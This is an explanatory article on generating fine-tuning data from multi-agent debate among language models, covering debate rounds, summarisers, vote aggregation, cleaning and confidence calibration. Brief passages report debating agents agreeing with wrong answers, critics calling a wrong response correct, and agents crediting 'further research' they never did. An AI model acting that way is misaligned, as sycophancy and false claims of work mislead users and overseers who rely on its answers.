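# Multi-agent debate among weaker language models as a source of fine-tuning data without human feedback

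## What is debate-generated training data, and why would anyone want it?

Debate-generated training data is text that several language models write while working on the same question. Each model answers, reads what the others wrote and answers again. After a few rounds, a vote or a summarising model reduces the exchange to one answer. Developers then fine-tune a model on these answers, which no person writes or rates. They hope that a group of middling models can catch enough of one another's mistakes to produce better answers than any of them would alone, and that a single model can then learn to match the group on its own.

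### Why people are the bottleneck

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this stage it can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller stage of training that corrects this. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. The model also learns any mistakes in the targets, so the method depends on a supply of good answers.

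For years, fine-tuning data came mainly from people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to help turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The contractors wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs on a set of about 33,000. A separate model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training. The contractors preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still described alignment methods as relying heavily on human demonstrations and preferences.

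*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes handwritten reasoning as expensive to collect, and building a set for each interesting problem as infeasible. A harder obstacle is that some tasks are too difficult for people to demonstrate or judge, whatever the budget. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how people become less able to help as tasks get harder. They can show a machine how to label a photograph. They can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly built robot, but they can still rate the robot's attempts. On some questions they can do neither, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives everyday examples of answers that are hard to check, such as a graduate-level physics solution, which takes an expert,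 and a literature review, which takes a great deal of time.

### Copying a stronger model, or learning from oneself

One way around the shortage is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM, a Google model, on solutions written by the 540-billion-parameter version. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the 8-billion version rose from 5.0% to 33.4% and the 62-billion version from 29.7% to 57.4%. The 62-billion version slightly outscored the largest model, which had scored 56.5% with one attempt per question. It helped that the researchers had kept only solutions that agreed with a majority vote, which is right more often than a single attempt. When the largest model trained on the same solutions, it reached 73.5%. Distillation requires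 a stronger model, so a developer who already has the best model can't use it to improve that model.

Licences set another limit. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and its *Business Terms* do the same for companies, with some exceptions. Anthropic also bars customers from using its services to train competing models without its approval. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation itself "widely used and legitimate" but accuses three Chinese laboratories of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

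The other substitute is the model's own writing. Training on all of it would mostly reinforce what the model already does, so improvement depends on a filter that keeps only the better answers.

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, filters a model's reasoning by checking its final answers against an answer key, so it needs questions whose answers are already known. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. Where the model failed, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%,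 about level with the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

Huang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote. PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the most common final answer became the label. One of their examples asks for a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two of the three solutions they print give $108. The third omits the appetiser, gives $96, and is left out of the training set. A majority can be wrong, and the procedure cannot detect when it is. But the more solutions agreed on an answer, the more often it was right, so wrong labels tended to bring fewer solutions into the training set.

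Fine-tuning on the surviving solutions raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, with one attempt per question, from 56.5% to 73.5%. A single attempt was then nearly as accurate as a vote over many attempts had been before the training (74.4%). The written reasoning mattered, since training on final answers alone raised the score to only 61.6%.

Debate-generated data is a variation on this recipe. A vote can only pick among answers that the model produced independently. If every attempt is wrong, the label is wrong too, and a correct step in one attempt cannot fix an error in another. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the general difficulty as finding a training signal stronger than what the model can currently produce. Debate, in which models respond to each other's attempts, is one proposed way to get that signal.

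### Multi-agent debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed the procedure that most later work builds on. In the first round, a program puts the same question separately to several copies of a model, called agents. It then shows each agent the others' answers and asks for an updated response, and can repeat this step for as many rounds as the experimenter likes. If the agents still disagree at the end, the program takes the majority answer. When there are many agents and the text gets long, the program can show each agent a summary of the other answers instead of the full versions.

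One of their worked examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round one, agent 2 finds the right total, 595, while agent 1 sets up a wrong equation, resorts to guessing and answers 225. In round two, agent 1 adopts the correct number of rubies, 140, but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In round three, it agrees on 595.

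That last step is a little awkward for anyone who wants to train on the text. Agent 1 agrees in its final message but shows no new arithmetic, so a reader cannot tell whether it found its mistake or just gave way. Du and colleagues observed that their agents were rather "agreeable". When the prompt presented the other answers as additional advice rather than as the basis for the new one, agents took longer to converge and ended up right more often.

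The tests covered six tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K, choosing good chess moves, choosing legal ones, exam questions from many subjects, and short biographies of computer scientists. Most runs used three agents and two rounds, all with the ChatGPT model of the time. In the version Du, Li and colleagues (2024) published a year later under the same title, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on the biographies from 66.0% to 73.8%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, but each figure had a margin of about four points, so that result alone is weak evidence. A majority vote without discussion produced about half the gain on both arithmetic and GSM8K.

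Du and colleagues show that in some debates every agent starts with a wrong answer and the group still finishes with the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not achieve. They also note that the answer agents converge on is not necessarily correct. In one example, when asked where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born, one agent answers Spain and another Cuba. A round later both answer Cuba and credit "further research", although the set-up gave them no means of doing any. A model trained on the whole exchange might learn the better answer, but it might also learn to claim research it hasn't done.

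Du and colleagues only prompted existing models, but they noted in their 2023 paper that debate "may be used to generate additional model training data" and so create a loop of self-improvement. The published version adds a practical reason for such training. Debate takes a lot of computation because several agents must write several answers to every question, and training the original model on the final answers would avoid that computation at the time of use. DebateGPT, which *ACC-Debate* (2024) describes as using debate to get higher-quality fine-tuning data, was an early attempt.

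### The other thing called debate

In AI safety, "debate" more often refers to a different procedure, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two agents each commit to an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the judge could supervise much more capable agents.

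In a judged debate about where to go on holiday, an agent that opens with Alaska and later switches to Hawaii has conceded and should lose. Multi-agent debate encourages such switches, because it works only if agents drop bad answers after seeing better ones. Judged debate also needs a judge, human or machine, whose verdict can serve as a reward for training the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters for judged debate and found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. That result concerns how well a judge can pick between two defended answers, so it isn't evidence that a group of cooperating agents writes good training answers.

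### What "weaker" and "without human feedback" mean

A "weaker" model is less capable than the best available, but not necessarily small or bad. In many studies, the debating agents are copies of the model that later trains on their output, so teacher and student start out equally capable. Distillation, by contrast, needs a teacher that is already more capable than the student. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses "weak" in a related but different sense, for models that supervise while a strong model does the debating.

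"Without human feedback" means only that no person writes or rates the answers on which the student trains. *Debate, Train, Evolve*, by Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that its training is "ground truth-free", which also rules out an answer key. Although nobody rated STaR's outputs, it would not qualify as ground truth-free because it uses an answer key.

People remain involved at other points. They usually supply the questions and prompts, and the choice of questions can affect the result. When Huang and colleagues replaced the real training questions with ones PaLM made up from ten real examples, the fine-tuned model scored 66.2% on GSM8K instead of 73.5%. The agents have often been trained on human ratings before the debate starts, and Du and colleagues suspect that this made theirs so agreeable. Finally, researchers need answers from outside the debate to check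 whether the student improved, and those answers often come from people.

### Two questions to keep apart

Huang and colleagues' headline result is a rise on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%, with both scores based on voting over many attempts. The fine-tuned model scores 73.5% when it answers each question once, and the difference between that and 82.1% comes from voting at the time of use. Papers on debate raise the same problem, since a fine-tuned model can answer alone or debate copies of itself, and a score from debate combines what the model learned with what the discussion added.

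The evidence has to answer two questions. The first is whether debate produces the right answer more often than a simpler method, such as a majority vote, given the same amount of computation. The second is whether a model trained on the debate's answers gets better at answering alone. Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because a model can copy the style of a good answer without acquiring the skill behind it. Even if the model does improve, debate may not be the reason. PaLM improved by 17 points after training on plain majority votes, so a model trained on debate has to outperform one trained on votes.

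## How does a debate among weaker models become a training set?

The process turns a list of questions into a file of questions and answers for training a model. The agents debate the questions, and a summariser condenses the other agents' answers before each revision. Many systems also collect confidence scores. A cleaning step removes examples that look unusable.

DebateGPT (Subramaniam, Torralba and Li, 2024) uses debate only to generate training data. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024; first titled *ACC-Debate*) explains that the result is a single model that answers on its own.

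In a made-up example, a bakery bakes 150 muffins, throws away 12 burnt ones and sells the rest in boxes of 6 at $9 a box. How much money does it take in? The 138 good muffins fill 23 boxes, so the answer is $207.

### Choosing the questions

Since the agents supply the answers, the developer needs only questions. These questions can come from an existing collection with the answers removed. A model can also write them by rewording old questions or starting from a template.

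Debate helps most on questions that the agents sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. If every agent solves the muffin problem at the first attempt, there is nothing to correct, and one agent's answer would have made the same training example. If every agent makes the same mistake, none of them is likely to notice it. Estornell and Liu analyse this danger mathematically in *Multi-LLM Debate*. When the agents are similar models, or give similar answers, a debate tends to settle on whatever most of them thought at the start, even if that is a shared misconception, perhaps from common training data. Du and colleagues did find debates that began with every agent wrong and ended with the right answer, but the danger remains for copies of one small model because they are about as similar as agents can be.

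With little computation, a developer can guess which questions will be useful by checking whether the models' first answers differ. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a system that labels text about mental health and online safety and starts a debate only when the agents' first answers differ. This saves a lot of computation, but when all the agents start with the same mistake, the system accepts it without debate.

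A program can count the votes for numerical answers such as $207 and $225. Open-ended questions, such as a request for a cover letter, need a model to compare or merge the answers because each one is usually worded differently.

### The first answers

In the first round, each agent sees only the question. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives a formal definition of what follows. Agent *i* is a language model *lᵢ*, and in each later round *t* it produces a response *gᵢ(t)*, which contains both an answer and the reasoning for it:

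*gᵢ(t)* ~ *lᵢ*( *P*( *q*, *oᵢ(t)*, *gᵢ(t − 1)* ) )

Here *q* is the question, *oᵢ(t)* is the other agents' responses from the previous round, *gᵢ(t − 1)* is the agent's own previous response, and *P* is the prompt that combines them. The ~ means that the model draws its response at random from the many it could write. If the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, this randomness is the only reason their first answers differ. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the diversity of the agents as one of the main factors in whether a debate helps.

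Suppose agent A gets $207 on the muffin problem. Agent B leaves out the burnt muffins, counts 25 boxes and gets $225. Agent C subtracts 12 boxes instead of 12 muffins and gets $117. All three answers differ, so a majority vote at this point has no winner.

Many systems also ask for a confidence score. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) includes a prompt that asks each agent for a reason, an answer and a score from 0 to 100, and instructs it to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to the other agents' scores. The scores arrive in the same response as the answers, so they take almost no extra computation. But they can mislead. Suppose A reports 80, B 90 and C 60. B is the most confident, but its answer is wrong.

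### The summariser

The next step is to give each agent the others' answers, most simply by pasting them in full into its prompt. This adds two answers to each prompt when there are three agents, but nine when there are ten, and much of that text repeats the same working in different words. The prompt grows further if it includes earlier rounds.

A summariser shortens this material. For each agent, it receives the other agents' answers and returns one passage describing what they answered and why. It leaves out the agent's own answer, which the agent already has. With three agents, the summariser runs three times, each time on a different pair of answers. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, use a step like this in every round after the first. They value it for removing repetition while keeping the important details.

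The summariser has to guess which details are important. It can easily omit a step that appears in only one answer, because what the answers have in common is easiest to summarise. When most of the group is wrong, that step may be the one the others need. The summariser can also easily omit doubts. For example, an agent may write that it is assuming the bakery sells only full boxes, and the summary may report only its answer of $207.

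The summariser reads the answers of A and B and writes a summary for agent C. It correctly reports that both agents divide the number of muffins by 6 and multiply by $9, and that they get $207 with confidence 80 and $225 with confidence 90. But it omits the subtraction of 12 muffins, which is the only difference between the right answer and the wrong one. C can then use only the confidence scores to choose between the two answers, and the wrong answer has the higher score.

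One way to avoid this kind of loss is to use a fixed template, as *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) does in its basic setting. A program fills in the question, each side's position and each argument, and joins them with words such as "while", "argue" and "compromise". The template can't leave out an argument, but it doesn't shorten the arguments either. Estornell and Liu select answers instead of rewriting them. One of their methods passes on a subset of answers chosen for how much they differ, which gives a lone dissenting answer a better chance of reaching the other agents.

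Subramaniam and colleagues found that removing the summaries lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 60.6% to 51.7% with GPT-3.5 and from 58.8% to 55.0% with Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

The fine-tuned agents in *Multiagent Finetuning* debate again during the test, and their scores come from that debate, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries produce better training data. GPT-3.5 may have lost some of the nine points because the discussion during the test was worse, and a student answering alone would not lose those. A cleaner experiment would train one student on data from debates with summaries and another on data from debates without them, then test both without debate.

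Some systems also use a summariser at the end, to write the final training answer. Summaries written between rounds should include disagreements, because the agent reading them can check the claims. "One agent got $225 because it ignored the burnt muffins" is useful there, but in a training answer it would teach the student to mention agents that don't exist. A mistake in the final answer also goes into the training set, while a bad summary between rounds misleads one agent for one round, and the other agents may still outvote it.

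### The second answers

Each agent answers again, with the question, its own first answer and the summary in its prompt. On the muffin problem, the second round might go like this:

| Agent | First answer (confidence) | Summary of the other answers | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $207 (80) | One fills 25 boxes and gets $225. One takes 12 boxes off and gets $117. | $207 |
| B | $225 (90) | Both allow for the burnt muffins, one by removing 12 muffins and one by removing 12 boxes. | $207 |
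| C | $117 (60) | Both divide by 6 and multiply by $9. They get $207 (80) and $225 (90). | $225 |

B finds its mistake because its summary mentions the burnt muffins. C swaps one wrong answer for another.

Unlike A in the example, real models often abandon a correct answer when both of the other agents disagree, and weaker models tend to be poor critics. Estornell and colleagues studied pairs of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in which an "actor" answers and a "critic" comments. In one puzzle about people swapping presents, the actor names the wrong present, and the untrained critic replies "Your response is correct" and adds a further reason to believe it. They found that untrained critics commonly agree in this way. They also tried ordinary debate among untrained copies of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy barely improved between the first round and the fifth.

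Training made the critics more willing to disagree, but it relied on knowing the correct answers, so a developer without ground truth can't use it. A simpler remedy is a better prompt. Srivastava and colleagues use one called Reflect-Critique-Refine, which gives agents an alternative to agreeing by explicitly instructing them to criticise and refine their reasoning.

In longer answers, agents can also reach agreement by omitting facts they disagree on, as Du and colleagues observed. This mostly improves the training data, because the student sees fewer doubtful claims. But the agents may drop true facts that only one of them knew along with the invented ones.

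### Turning several answers into one

The debate produces one answer per agent, but a training example usually needs only one answer. When answers are short, the program can take the most common one. A and B now agree on $207, so the muffin problem has a consensus answer, and it is correct. If B had received a summary as poor as C's and stayed at $225, the program would have accepted $225 as the consensus in the same way.

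Sometimes a debate ends without a majority answer. *CortexDebate* (2025) takes a vote on the last round and, if every agent gives a different answer, counts the question as wrong. That rule is sensible for scoring a system on a test, but it makes more sense to drop the question when building a training set. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* breaks ties either by picking one of the tied answers at random or by asking another model to read every round, including the confidence scores, and choose. Random picks make poor training labels. If two different answers tie, at most one of them is right, so the label will be wrong at least half the time.

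A judge that reads the debate could do better than a vote, but a more capable judge doesn't necessarily help much. In *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, two versions of ChatGPT debated commonsense questions, and adding GPT-4 as a judge raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on three tests. Using a stronger judge also makes the method depend on a stronger teacher, which it was supposed to avoid.

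A vote picks the final number but doesn't supply an explanation. The explanation matters, since Huang and colleagues' model learned far more from written solutions than from final answers alone. The program can copy the solution of an agent that gave the winning answer, or a summariser can write a new solution from all the last answers. A new solution can be clearer than any of the originals, but it may also mix correct steps from one agent with a wrong total from another. Comparing its final number with the vote's result catches the most obvious cases.

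For open-ended requests, some systems edit an existing answer instead of taking a vote. *CoEvol* (2024) has agents debate how to improve the answer, turns the debate into advice, edits the answer and has a judge assess the result.

### Cleaning

Some cleaning is routine, such as removing duplicates and answers that break off or never reach a result. Debate answers need further cleaning because the participants refer to each other. In one answer that Estornell and colleagues print, about the psychology of initiation rites, the model credits its points to "Person 0" and "Person 1". A student trained on many such answers could start citing people who aren't there. It could also learn to repeat leftover confidence scores and phrases like "after considering the other solutions".

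Subramaniam and colleagues avoid much of this by training the agents that write first answers only on what those agents wrote before seeing anyone else's answer. They keep a first-round answer only if its result matches the majority at the end of the debate. On the muffin problem, this rule would keep A's first answer and drop those of B and C. If no agent gets the right answer in the first round, there is nothing worth keeping, even if the group works it out later. They make some use of such corrections by training separate critic agents on them.

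A developer can also keep only unanimous answers. This should reduce the number of wrong labels, but it removes many of the harder questions, where debate was supposed to help. It would remove the muffin problem, for example, even though the consensus answer is correct.

Estornell and colleagues use an answer key to estimate how useful a single message is. They run the next round several times from that message and measure how often the answer is right. They generate one message normally and another from a model that has seen the correct answer in its prompt. If the second message raises the estimated accuracy by more than a set threshold, they train the model to prefer it. They also do the reverse with messages steered towards a wrong answer, and discard cases where steering makes little difference.

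Cleaning can remove badly written solutions, but without an answer key it can't directly detect wrong answers. A clear, well-formatted solution ending in $225 would pass all the routine checks.

### Fine-tuning the student

For the muffin problem, the stored example pairs a prompt, which is the original question word for word, with a target answer. The target might read: "After throwing away 12 muffins, the bakery has 150 − 12 = 138. These fill 138 ÷ 6 = 23 boxes. At $9 a box, it takes in 23 × $9 = $207." The example leaves out the wrong answers, the summaries and the scores. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student on pairs like this one.

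Other systems keep more of the discussion. Srivastava and colleagues train a single model using debate traces. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it a text to copy.

Estornell and colleagues ran the DebateGPT recipe as a baseline for their own method, using three small models and five tests of reading, reasoning, science and general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tests, in per cent.

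| Model | Debate without training | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | DebateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 70.6 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

DebateGPT does best overall for each model, but its average lead over ordinary fine-tuning is less than one point, and it does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on 5 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The largest gains over untrained debate were on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where Gemma-2 rose from 75.9% to 81.2% and Mistral from 79.8% to 84.8%. Llama-3 barely improved on the same test, from 81.1% to 81.5%.

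These scores are a strange way to judge DebateGPT, which trains a model to answer alone, because Estornell and colleagues measured all of them after five rounds of debate. They explain the weak results on BoolQ in a similar way, saying that such training improves single answers but does little for collaboration. A student could have become much better at answering alone and still show little gain in these scores if debate already fixed most of the same mistakes in the untrained model.

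### Ten calls per example

Making the muffin example took ten calls to a language model, for three first answers, three summaries, three revised answers and one final consolidation. In general, *N* agents debating for *R* rounds need *N*(2*R* − 1) + 1 calls. With three rounds, three agents would need 16 calls and five agents would need 26. A training set of 10,000 examples at ten calls each requires 100,000 calls.

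Two simple changes can reduce the number of model calls. If a program counts the votes and copies a winning agent's working, the last call is unnecessary. If the agents debate only when they disagree, a question they agree on immediately needs only three answers and perhaps a consolidation.

Summaries add computation in a debate this small, but they shorten each agent's prompt. Without them, each of the three agents reads the other two answers, which makes six readings. With them, the summariser does the same six readings and writes three summaries, which the agents must also read. A single summary of all three answers would need one call instead of three, but it would include each agent's own answer as part of the group's opinion, which could make a mistaken agent more confident in its answer.

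The same ten calls could instead produce ten independent answers to the muffin problem and a majority vote among them, with no summariser that could leave out the burnt muffins.

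## Do the confidence scores help?

A majority vote counts every agent equally, however confident it is. Confidence scores are meant to give more influence to the agents that are more likely to be right. Systems such as DebateGPT collect them while generating training data. A developer can show them to the other agents, use them to weight the final vote, or drop training examples with low scores.

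Confidence scores have usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points in tests of debate as a way to answer questions. The gains depend on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and most ways of getting scores that do this need questions with known answers. There is much less evidence about how the scores affect a student model trained on the debate.

### Where a score comes from

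The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. Zhu and colleagues have each agent end its response with a whole number from 0 to 10. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* describes asking in a separate turn, after the model has answered. A model can give different numbers on different attempts, so Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, asked three times and took the average. Asking works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

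Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as it writes. ConfMAD, the system in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, multiplies the probabilities of the *n* tokens in the final answer and takes the *n*th root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For example, an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 scores √0.54, or about 0.73.

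In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) instead used entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, to measure how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each position. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. They averaged it over the whole response.

Models give some answers, such as "yes", a high probability whatever the question is. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that the same answer gets when the question is blank. Probability methods need almost no extra computation, but they work only if the developer can see the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

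The third source is agreement among repeated answers, which Huang and colleagues found to be a sign of accuracy. If 7 out of 10 answers match, the score is 0.7. Yoffe and colleagues describe sampling methods of this kind as generally better than token probabilities, though they require more computation. The first round of a debate already provides a crude version of this score, but with three agents it can only be one third, two thirds or one.

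### When a score can be trusted

A score is well calibrated if answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · | acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ) |

To compute it, a researcher sorts *n* answers into bins by score (ConfMAD uses ten). For each bin *B*ₘ, acc is the share of answers that were right and conf is the average score. The formula averages the gap between acc and conf across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

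Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.60, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.70, which is 0.20 below the agent's confidence. Accuracy in the second bin is 0.60, which matches it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score. An agent that is right on 55% of questions and reports 55% every time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. To be useful in a debate, scores also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One way to test this is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. Yoffe and colleagues' entropy scores succeeded about 63% of the time, not much better than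 the 50% expected from guessing.

Stated scores tend to be too high. In the ConfMAD study, scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an ECE of 19.3 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which converts a raw score *s* into a probability σ(*As* + *B*), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. They chose *A* and *B* to fit a set of questions with known answers, and the ECE on those same questions fell to 1.8. The correction helped much less in finished debates, where it reduced the ECE from about 22 points to between 9 and 12.

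Platt scaling needs questions with known answers, and ConfMAD used 1,000 of them for BBH alone. A method that uses Platt scaling therefore depends on ground truth.

*CortexDebate* uses a cruder correction that needs no answers. It lowers scores above 0.8 to 0.8 and scores between 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.6, because overconfident agents can otherwise dominate a debate. On the muffin problem, agent A was right with a score of 80 and agent B was wrong with 90. The cap gives both of them 0.8, which removes B's undeserved lead but would also remove a deserved one.

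### How much should a confident vote count?

Suppose that one of two answers, A or B, is right, and that both are equally likely before anyone responds. Agent *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, and the agents make their mistakes independently. If A is right, the probability of seeing the actual votes is the product of *pᵢ* for every agent that chose A and 1 − *pᵢ* for every agent that chose B. If B is right, the two swap places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

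odds of A = ∏(chose A) *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) × ∏(chose B) (1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ*

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds of A) = Σ(chose A) ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) − Σ(chose B) ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))

So each vote should have the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the log-odds, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. An agent with *p* = 0.5 gets a weight of zero because its vote is no better than a coin toss.

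Now suppose two agents choose A with confidence 0.55 each, and one agent chooses B with confidence 0.90. The votes for A weigh about 0.20 each, or 0.40 together, while the vote for B weighs 2.20. B wins, and if the scores are accurate, B is right about 86% of the time.

If the third agent is really right only 55% of the time, all three votes should count equally and the plain majority was the better rule. In such cases the majority's answer, A, is right 55% of the time and the third agent's answer, B, 45%, so trusting the score lowers accuracy by ten points. But a score of 90% could be far too high and still lead to the right choice, because B is more likely to be right whenever the third agent's true accuracy is above about 60%.

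Log-odds weights are very sensitive to extreme confidence scores. An agent that reports 100% gets an infinite weight and outvotes any number of others. Adding up the scores is less sensitive. In the example, this gives 1.10 for A and 0.90 for B, so the majority's answer, A, wins.

The derivation also assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. This is a poor assumption for copies of one model, especially once they have read each other's answers. Elahi and colleagues measured the effect in debates between two agents. If both agents give the same answer with 0.80 confidence, the log-odds rule puts the combined confidence at 0.94. They multiplied the total log-odds by a discount and chose its size using questions with known answers. The best discount had a median of 0.65 across 120 settings and was below 1 in all but two of them. A discount of 0.65 lowers the combined confidence in this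 example to 0.86. The discount roughly halved the ECE, from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated scores.

This discount never changes which answer wins, because it shrinks both sides equally. But it matters when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed confidence. With a threshold of 0.90, this answer would enter the training set under the uncorrected rule but not under the corrected one.

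### Showing scores to the other agents

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) combined both uses of scores. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each answered a question and stated their confidence. Then, for up to three rounds, each chatbot saw all the answers, explanations and scores. On most tests, the prompt also included a few human explanations that had previously led another agent to correct a mistake. The discussion stopped once all three agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, the answer was chosen by a vote weighted by their confidence scores, after a fixed adjustment to those scores.

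ReConcile did up to 11.4% better than the leading earlier debate method, but that method used three copies of ChatGPT, so the confidence scores weren't the only difference. Chen and colleagues found that using different models was critical. They also found that an unweighted vote worked well and that adjusted weights were only slightly better. Most of the tests used samples of 100 questions, so one question changes accuracy by one percentage point.

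Yoffe and colleagues better isolated the effect of the scores. Three copies of Mistral 7B debated for three rounds with or without entropy scores. One version wrote the scores into the prompt as numbers from 1 to 10. Another changed the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next, so that text from confident agents had more influence. Every version chose the final answer by ordinary majority vote.

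The average accuracy was 53% without scores, 54% with scores in the prompt and 55% with altered attention. These differences are about as large as the margins of error. With Llama-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the figures were 63%, 63% and 64%.

The researchers then replaced the entropy scores with perfect ones, using the answer key to mark every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1. Mistral's accuracy rose to only 57% when the prompt contained these scores, but to 67% when they controlled attention. Weak scores were therefore only part of the problem, since the agents made little use of even perfect scores in the prompt.

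The prompt version also rescaled the scores in each debate so that they averaged about 5. If all three agents have equally low confidence, each gets about 5, just as they would if all three had equally high confidence. These scores can help an agent choose between two answers, but a developer can't use them to decide which questions to drop.

ConfMAD produced larger gains by pairing different models. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The models answered independently in the first round, then discussed their answers for two more. The tests were BIGGSM (long calculation problems), BBH, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), with 400 to 2,000 questions each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with stated confidence scores adjusted by Platt scaling.

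| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Test | Better model alone | Debate without scores | Debate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BBH | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4 | BBH | 71.8 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
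| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

Confidence scores helped in all eight cases, by 2.9 to 4.8 points. Part of the gain comes from how ties between two agents were broken, since the more confident agent won when there were scores and the choice was random when there weren't.

Each agent's accuracy in the last round gives a rough idea of how much choosing the more confident agent helped. On MMLU without scores, GPT-4o-mini finished at 79.8% and Llama at 76.7%. Settling disagreements at random should give the average of the two, about 78.3%, which matches the table. With scores, the agents finished at 81.0% and 83.1%, and random choices would have given about 82%. Roughly four of the 4.8 points gained therefore came from the agents answering better, and about one came from choosing the more confident agent.

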